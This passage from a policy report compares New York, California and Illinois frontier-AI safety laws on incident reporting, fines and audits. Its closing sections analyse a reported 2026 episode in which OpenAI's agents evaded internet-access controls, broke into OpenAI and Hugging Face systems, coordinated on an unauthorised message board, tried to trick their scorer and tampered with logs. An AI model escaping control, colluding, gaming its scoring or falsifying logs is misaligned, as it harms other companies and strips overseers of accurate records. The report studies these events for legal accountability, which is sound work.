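The shorter deadline does matter for the one kind of incident that does not require harm, in which a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer has 72 hours to report this in New York, compared with 15 days in California. A company in New York also cannot avoid the deadline by putting off a formal conclusion, because the 72 hours can also start when it learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

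DIGIT has clarified in its guidance that the 24-hour emergency alert does not replace the 72-hour report to the state, according to Infobae. A developer facing an imminent danger has to send both.

The June bill required advance reporting of stolen weights only when there was evidence of increased risk, so the San Francisco Public Press went too far in calling the requirement "unconditional". Hochul could have objected that such evidence is hard to judge, but she accepted a rule on deception that requires companies to make much the same judgement, about whether a deceptive model has raised the risk of catastrophe.

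### What the 95 percent estimate measures

The San Francisco Public Press also estimated that New York's text matched California's by about 95 percent in the "industry-friendly provisions" that lawmakers had transplanted from SB 53. The newspaper did not explain how it chose the provisions or compared the wording, and passages selected because they were copied will naturally match well. The estimate leaves out the new office and the ownership disclosures, which California's law does not have.

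Most of the law clearly came from California. Even the legislature's findings on the benefits of AI for New Yorkers mention wildfire forecasting, an example better suited to California.

The proportion of matching words is still a poor guide to how similar two laws are in practice. Replacing "15 days" with "72 hours" barely changes that proportion, but it cuts the time a company has to report to a fifth. The San Francisco Public Press noted that the new definition of an incident took only 12 lines. Those lines make up less than 3 percent of the amendment, but they probably weakened the state's early warning more than any other passage.

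The newspaper also described the two laws as nearly indistinguishable in their regulatory effect. That was reasonable for the duties as they stood on the day Hochul signed the amendment, but it may become less accurate if DIGIT uses its power to make rules.

### How far industry influence explains the rewrite

Gounardes blamed pressure from venture capitalists for undercutting much of what he had achieved. He told the San Francisco Public Press that Andreessen Horowitz and industry groups had used a "tag-team approach" to disparage the bill during the negotiations. He said Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach to defining incidents and "we could not get them to see our point of view". Gounardes took part in the talks, so his account is good evidence that Hochul's office made that decision, but he may not know who had persuaded it.

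Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that technology lobbyists had negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to SB 53. This is the most direct published statement that companies helped shape the rewrite, although Axios did not name the lobbyists or give a source.

Lapowsky reported that Tech:NYC liked some passages of the RAISE Act that Hochul did not keep, which suggests that she was not working through the group's requests.

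Other companies may have wanted more than Tech:NYC did and spoken to the governor's office directly. Hochul's staff may have found it easier to adopt a complete law that Newsom had already signed than to edit the June bill clause by clause. Or Hochul may have asked for more than she expected to get, since she gave up several points within two weeks. Lapowsky's anonymous sources disliked the proposal and had an interest in making it look extreme. Tech:NYC declined to comment.

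These explanations have different implications for how much industry mattered in Albany. Whichever is right, by copying SB 53, Hochul also copied the changes that California's lawmakers had made in August and September, including the rule that stolen weights count only after an injury. Companies did not have to win that argument again in New York. Comparing the final RAISE Act only with requests made in Albany would therefore understate their influence, at least on the definitions, where the evidence from California is strongest. The copying also brought in the $500 million revenue threshold, although California's main trade groups had opposed any threshold based on a developer's size.

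Hochul often softens bills before she signs them, so the softening of the RAISE Act does not by itself show that the industry's campaign worked. That same month she signed a prison reform bill in which AI companies had no stake. It had originally required officials to send footage of a death in custody to the attorney general within 72 hours, but the final agreement called only for "a good faith effort", according to Monday Morning Memo. However, she seldom replaces a whole bill with another state's law, and in this case she used the one that companies had been recommending.

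In her approval memo, Hochul justified the changes by saying the bill lacked specificity. This is partly convincing, because the June bill left "unreasonable risk" and "appropriate" safeguards undefined, while S8828 lists ten subjects for a safety plan and says what a transparency report must contain. But it doesn't explain why she cut the fines, which were already exact sums, or removed the rule on distilled models, which had a definition and a dollar threshold. The rewrite also removed most of the June bill's vague duties instead of defining them.

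The memo also included a promise that developers could describe the limits of what they knew when reporting an incident with a model that an unconnected company had modified. S8828 has no such clause. Developers can probably do this anyway, since the law requires only a short description of the incident, and they can amend their reports later.

### One standard for two states

Hochul publicly argued that the rewrite created a "unified benchmark" for the country's leading technology states. According to Andrews, OpenAI and Anthropic also told The New York Times that similar laws in two large states were good for AI policy. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, called the combination "a big step in the right direction", though it still preferred a federal law.

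Uniform laws save companies work. If two states define a catastrophe differently, a company has to run two sets of assessments or design one that satisfies both, which takes time from people who could be working on safety. Uniform laws also make it easier for the public to compare companies, because the companies answer the same questions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats the safety plans and transparency reports required by the two laws as identical. They nearly are, so most companies can use the same documents for both.

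This is a good explanation for the borrowed definitions and the format of the disclosures, but not for the lower fines or the removal of the release ban. A company that obeys both laws pays no fines in either state, so a higher maximum in New York would not have complicated compliance. The ban would not have conflicted with SB 53, which does not require companies to release dangerous models. New York could have adopted California's definitions and documents and kept its own ban and fines.

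New York's final law omits SB 53's whistleblower protections, so uniformity was not the only aim. Lawmakers may not have restored the protections because Bores believed that existing state labour law covered most of the same conduct. The law also differs from California's on deadlines, ownership and rule-making. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) concluded that New York had still created "another unique state standard".

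Another problem with the case for uniformity is that large developers already had to follow SB 53, so copying it would have changed little except to let New York's attorney general enforce the same rules. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between that and a veto, and feared that a law meant as a minimum would "suddenly become the ceiling". The changes the sponsors won partly addressed this concern. Bores said they had "moved it beyond SB 53", but this also made the two laws less alike.

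### The federal order against state AI laws

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December, in the middle of the negotiations. It directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine describes three arguments against these laws: that rules against bias force models to produce false results, that mandatory disclosures violate the First Amendment, and that a patchwork of state laws burdens interstate commerce. The order also put states' federal broadband funding at risk.

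Trump signed the order two days after Hochul sent her proposal, so it cannot have prompted the proposal. She may have expected the order, though, because he had said that week that he would sign one. Some people had also suggested SB 53 as a basis for a national standard, so a governor worried about federal pre-emption (federal law overriding state law) might have thought California's text safer.

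The rewrite would have helped defend the law against only some of these attacks. Similar laws in two states look less like a patchwork, which helps against the interstate commerce argument. The limit to models developed, deployed or operating in New York may help too, but the June bill already had it. The rewrite did not help against the First Amendment argument, because it removed the release ban, which does not force anyone to speak, and added new documents that companies have to publish.

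Hochul did not publicly cite the order as a reason for weakening the bill. She gave federal inaction as a reason to sign it, and Berman and Oberfield called the signature "an ostensible act of defiance". In March 2026 she signed the amendment even though the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. The order may have made her more cautious, but if her main concern had been avoiding a federal lawsuit, she could have vetoed the bill.

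### Learning from a law that had not yet started

Hochul could also have chosen California's approach because she thought it worked better, but she can't have based that judgment on SB 53's results. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, almost two weeks after she and the sponsors had settled their terms. When she proposed the approach, no company had filed an incident report under the law, and no court had interpreted it.

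New York could still have learned from how California wrote its law. The Working Group had spent months on the evidence, two legislative committees had published detailed analyses, and companies and advocates had scrutinized the drafts. A small staff in Albany with two weeks to rewrite a technical bill could sensibly borrow from that work. But California had adopted its definition of an incident late and without publishing a reason, so New York copied it without the evidence needed to justify it. Gounardes considered the definition a mistake and told the governor's office so.

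The later start date gave the Department of Financial Services time to build an office, which it could not have done in 90 days, and lets New York watch California's law operate for a year before enforcing its own. DIGIT's annual reports and rulemaking power give the state ways to act on what it learns. The Working Group had a similar sequence in mind, with disclosure first and stricter rules later if the evidence supported them.

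Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reported that by September 2026 Hochul's government was studying stricter additions to the RAISE Act, including emergency mechanisms to isolate or shut down an advanced model that was out of control. SB 1047 had included a shutdown requirement two years earlier, but even the June version of the RAISE Act did not.

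## Audit laws and AI incidents in 2026

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, copies much of SB 53 but adds the yearly audit that California and New York had dropped. It partly disproved one critic's fear, during the talks over the RAISE Act, that SB 53 would become the most any state required of AI companies rather than the minimum it was meant to be. In September Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, though neither requires an AI company to hire one. All three states still define a reportable incident in the same narrow way. This definition leaves much to a company's judgement, as a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July shows.

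### How Illinois brought back the audit

Like the California and New York laws, Illinois's SB 315 places its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must have safety plans and yearly audits from 2028.

The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor's report, signed by the lead auditor, states whether the developer substantially complied with the law's rules on safety plans, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the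 redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

The Illinois audit starts two years earlier than the one that California's lawmakers removed from SB 53, and more of its results are public.

But the Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company follows its own plan. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the audits confirm that companies comply "with their own standards". A company with a weak plan can pass by following it, and a company that does badly in its audit can still release its model. The audit makes it harder for a company to publish a good plan and then ignore it, but it doesn't replace SB 1047's release ban or its duty of reasonable care.

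Most of the law's other provisions came from New York and California. New York supplied the 72-hour reporting deadline, the ownership filings and the maximum fines of $1 million and $3 million, while California supplied the whistleblower protections. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates as one way Illinois goes beyond California, but SB 53 already requires both.

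Illinois also adopted a stricter version of California's clause on accepting equivalent federal rules. The federal rules must include independent audits, so a company can't avoid audits by following a weaker federal law. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would meet that condition if it passed in its June 2026 form, because it would require licensed outside bodies to check large developers twice a year.

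Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement* records that the bill began in January 2025 as a technical change to a law on predatory lending. Its first draft therefore doesn't help in judging whether lawmakers narrowed the bill. The Senate adopted four floor amendments, the first of which replaced the whole text, and passed the bill on 21 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. The legislature finished work on the bill by the end of that month.

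OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the bill before Pritzker signed it, as staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) noted in an analysis of SB 813. Lawmakers hoped the three states together could set a national standard. They estimated that the three account for about 40 percent of the American AI market, Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois.

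### California regulates auditors without requiring audits

According to the same staff analysis, California had not enacted any bill requiring independent audits of AI systems as of July 2026. SB 53 was one of several bills that had lost such a requirement. SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, lost its audit requirement before it passed, and SB 503, a bill on biased AI in health care, also lost its requirement. This makes it less likely that frontier developers alone were behind the cut to SB 53, since other lawmakers were giving up audits in bills that had little to do with catastrophic risk.

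The staff found a possible reason in a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups. The groups wrote that the AI auditing business was "virtually non-existent", with no settled procedures and no professional body to discipline a bad auditor. The staff concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules about who could audit AI, and by what standards.

AB 1405, by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, addresses the first half of that problem. From 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell or carry out the AI audits it covers. The public can report misconduct, and the Government Operations Agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

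The bill had nearly failed a year earlier. The agency told the California Senate Committee on Appropriations (2025) that the programme could cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The committee held the bill on 29 August 2025 (LegiScan, *Legislative Research*), the same day the Assembly Appropriations Committee cut the audits from SB 53.

Lawmakers weakened AB 1405 when they revived it. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a record of the bill's versions, shows that they delayed its start from 2027 to 2029. They also dropped rules that barred auditors from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months, or taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with a company only while they are auditing it. It also includes a general ban on conflicts of interest and exempts some licensed accountants, who already have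 a regulator, from part of the rules.

One argument for the looser rules is that a strict ban could leave the state with hardly any auditors, since few people know how to test a frontier model and many of them have worked for AI companies. But an auditor who hopes to join a company soon after auditing it has a reason to go easy on it. The trade groups themselves had demanded guarantees that auditors would be impartial before companies should have to rely on them.

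State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 changed more. The table shows three versions of the bill, using CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the committee's analysis and the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

| Version | Who oversees the outside assessors | What an assessment does for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | The attorney general, who designates private bodies to certify models | Courts presume that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, unless the injured person shows otherwise |
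| June 2026 | A new commission of seven, which sets minimum and advanced safety standards | No presumption |
| Signed in September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency, which designates expert auditors under criteria due by 2028 | A court may consider the audit, but it does not settle the case |

Not all of these cuts favoured companies. Lawmakers removed the early version's presumption, which would have protected certified developers from lawsuits. Dropping the commission was closer to what industry wanted. The Chamber of Commerce had argued that seven people could not know enough to set standards for every use of AI. Lawmakers deleted the commission and its standards on 24 August. The next day the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, welcomed that change and a new clause stating that no company has to undergo an audit.

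The alliance still opposed the bill, arguing that it was premature to regulate expert auditors before California had decided which AI systems needed an audit. The Chamber's coalition had objected to audits because there were no properly regulated auditors. Each argument is reasonable by itself, but a legislature that accepted both could neither require audits nor regulate auditors. SB 813 and AB 1405 at least break this deadlock, which will weaken the Chamber's objection to a later bill that requires audits.

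The Senate had passed an earlier version of SB 813 by 31 votes to 7, and it accepted the final one by 37 to 0. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reported that the law creates the commission, but that describes the text before August. The final law instead requires the agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presented the law as a message that California was taking the lead on assessing AI's risks, but Illinois had already gone further on frontier models.

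### Why OpenAI and Anthropic supported the audit laws

Anthropic endorsed both California bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them hours before Newsom signed them, according to Gizmodo. In 2025, OpenAI had opposed SB 53, which required no audits by the time it passed.

One explanation is that the companies changed their minds as the evidence changed. This is better documented for Anthropic. In March 2024 it wrote that some form of outside testing would probably become a legal requirement, but that nobody yet knew what the tests should be and the way to find out was to try. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the risks were now "clearly here". He compared frontier models to aircraft and called for mandatory outside testing, with the government able to block or reverse a release. Anthropic had anticipated such a change in 2024, so the new position doesn't look sudden.

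OpenAI's chief of public affairs, Chris Lehane, gave a similar reason in September, writing that a "new chapter in AI capabilities" called for a new chapter in policy. The Hugging Face break-in may have influenced that statement, but it can't explain OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill, which came before the break-in.

A less flattering explanation is that the companies supported these laws because they could easily comply with them. Illinois took most of its law's text from SB 53, which Anthropic had helped to shape, and its audits test companies against their own plans. OpenAI already lets outside researchers examine some of its work, so a compulsory audit may be less of a burden for it than for a more secretive rival. The two California laws impose no new duty on frontier developers, so the companies gave up almost nothing by supporting them.

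Anthropic's proposals of June 2026 are hard to reconcile with that explanation. They would give outside evaluators access to the company's most capable models and an unredacted copy of its risk report. The evaluators would publish a judgement on whether the company had assessed the danger correctly, which goes well beyond checking that it followed its plan. Amodei's proposed power to block releases resembles the release ban in SB 1047, a bill his company worked to soften in 2024. But a company risks little by proposing rules that no legislature is about to pass. Anthropic's response to a bill that includes such powers and has enough votes to pass would be a better test.

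OpenAI's position is less clear. It belongs to the Business Software Alliance, which still opposed SB 813 two weeks before OpenAI endorsed the bill. The alliance may not represent OpenAI's view, since most of its members are business software companies whose interests differ from a frontier developer's. But OpenAI's endorsement came after lawmakers had removed the commission and made clear that audits were voluntary, so it is little evidence of whether the company would accept a mandatory audit.

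There is therefore stronger evidence that Anthropic really changed its view than that OpenAI did, and support for the Illinois law is better evidence of such a change than support for the California laws. The two explanations can also both be true, since a company may come to believe in audits and still prefer the kind that suits it.

### The Hugging Face break-in under four definitions

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. A research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible, and the models were running with reduced safeguards.

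OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, to examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that agents coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). Agents also spent days working on ways to trick the program that scored their work into accepting cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

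A developer's duty to report such an event depends on which text applies. Only the final version of SB 53 was in force that July. New York had repealed the RAISE Act's June 2025 text in March, and the amended version takes effect in 2027. The comparison below is an interpretation of the four texts, not a legal finding. It assumes that the main model passed the computing threshold and had enough connection with New York for that state's law to apply. The first assumption is likely true, since OpenAI compares the model's scale to that of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its flagship models.

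| Text | Reportable? | What the answer depends on | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Very likely | Property damage after a loss of control, or deception outside a test designed to provoke it | 15 days |
| SB 53, final text | Arguable | Deception that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Very likely | A failure of controls that shows an increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours |
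| RAISE Act, as amended | Arguable | The same as final SB 53 | 72 hours |

The July draft of SB 53, as summarised by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, counted a loss of control as an incident if it caused "damage to rights in money or property". A break-in to a company's servers fits that wording fairly well, because the company has to pay to investigate and repair them. The final text counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, which a purely digital break-in will hardly ever do, however serious it is. Cyberattacks are one of the main dangers the law addresses, but they mostly damage property.

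Harm from a catastrophic risk is also reportable under the final text, but nothing in the published accounts suggests harm large enough to qualify.

**The exception for evaluations.** The remaining rule, on deception, does not require any harm. Both versions of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act exclude deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", where "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer to get around its controls. On the more natural reading, the exception covers only tests in which researchers deliberately tempt a model to deceive them, not every test in which a model happens to do so. It would then not cover OpenAI's evaluation, which tested its agents' ability to find and exploit security flaws.

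OpenAI could reply that the test invited attempts to break out, because it had reduced the safeguards and set the models to work on breaking into systems. It could also argue that most of what the agents did was evasion, not deception. The strongest counterargument to the second argument is that the agents tried to tamper with logs, and false logs mislead the people who rely on them.

The final California text also requires that the deception demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The break-in involved two of the kinds of conduct that the law associates with catastrophe: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and escape from the developer's control. If agents can organise such an attack on one company without human direction, it is reasonable to think that a much more damaging attack has become more likely.

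A developer in OpenAI's position probably should have reported the episode, because SB 53 also covers risks from internal use. But it could conclude in good faith that it didn't have to. OpenAI says in its technical report that the guardrails in its products would have detected the activity as unsafe, so the episode may be weak evidence about the models that customers use.

The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have left less doubt about what counted as an incident. An incident did not have to involve deception or injury, and the Act's list made no exception for incidents during evaluations. A developer could still have disputed whether the evidence showed an increased risk, but not whether its controls had failed.

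The difference between the June RAISE Act and the final SB 53 matters more for the earlier escapes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. Each escape could have counted as a failure of controls under the June RAISE Act. In that case, New York would have been entitled to hear about the problem before another company was harmed. The final SB 53 would have covered an earlier escape only if it involved deception and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

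Even a strict reporting rule might not have produced a warning, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. But the RAISE Act's reporting deadline can start once a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, which gives companies a legal reason to take early signs seriously.

### What the public can find out

OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the break-in on 21 July. A 72-hour deadline counted from that day would have expired on 24 July, and a 15-day deadline on 5 August. Both would have expired earlier if OpenAI had discovered the incident before that day.

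California's law prevents the public from checking whether a developer met such a deadline. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in 2025 that reports to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from the state's public records law. The office will send legislators a yearly summary from 2027, but it must combine the reports and remove the names. Outsiders may never learn whether a company reported an incident unless the company discloses it or the state sues the company for not reporting.

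The public learned more about this incident from OpenAI than the state would have learned from the short description in an SB 53 report. OpenAI's technical report is 37 pages long and the outside investigators' report is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total.

However, OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which left out the weeks in which it had missed the warning signs. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. It acknowledges that a full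 inquiry could take weeks or months. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act requires such an inquiry.

The Illinois audits will fill part of this gap starting in 2028. Illinois requires safety plans to cover risks from internal use, so an auditor could ask whether a company monitored its research models as promised. The plans must also explain how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but Illinois copied California's definition of those incidents. An auditor may therefore find that a company fully followed its plan but had no duty to tell the state about a break-in that injured nobody.

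California has no routine way to correct this, because the yearly review by its Department of Technology does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. New York's new office will recommend changes to the state's law from 2028, and Illinois's emergency management agency will do the same in its state from 2029.
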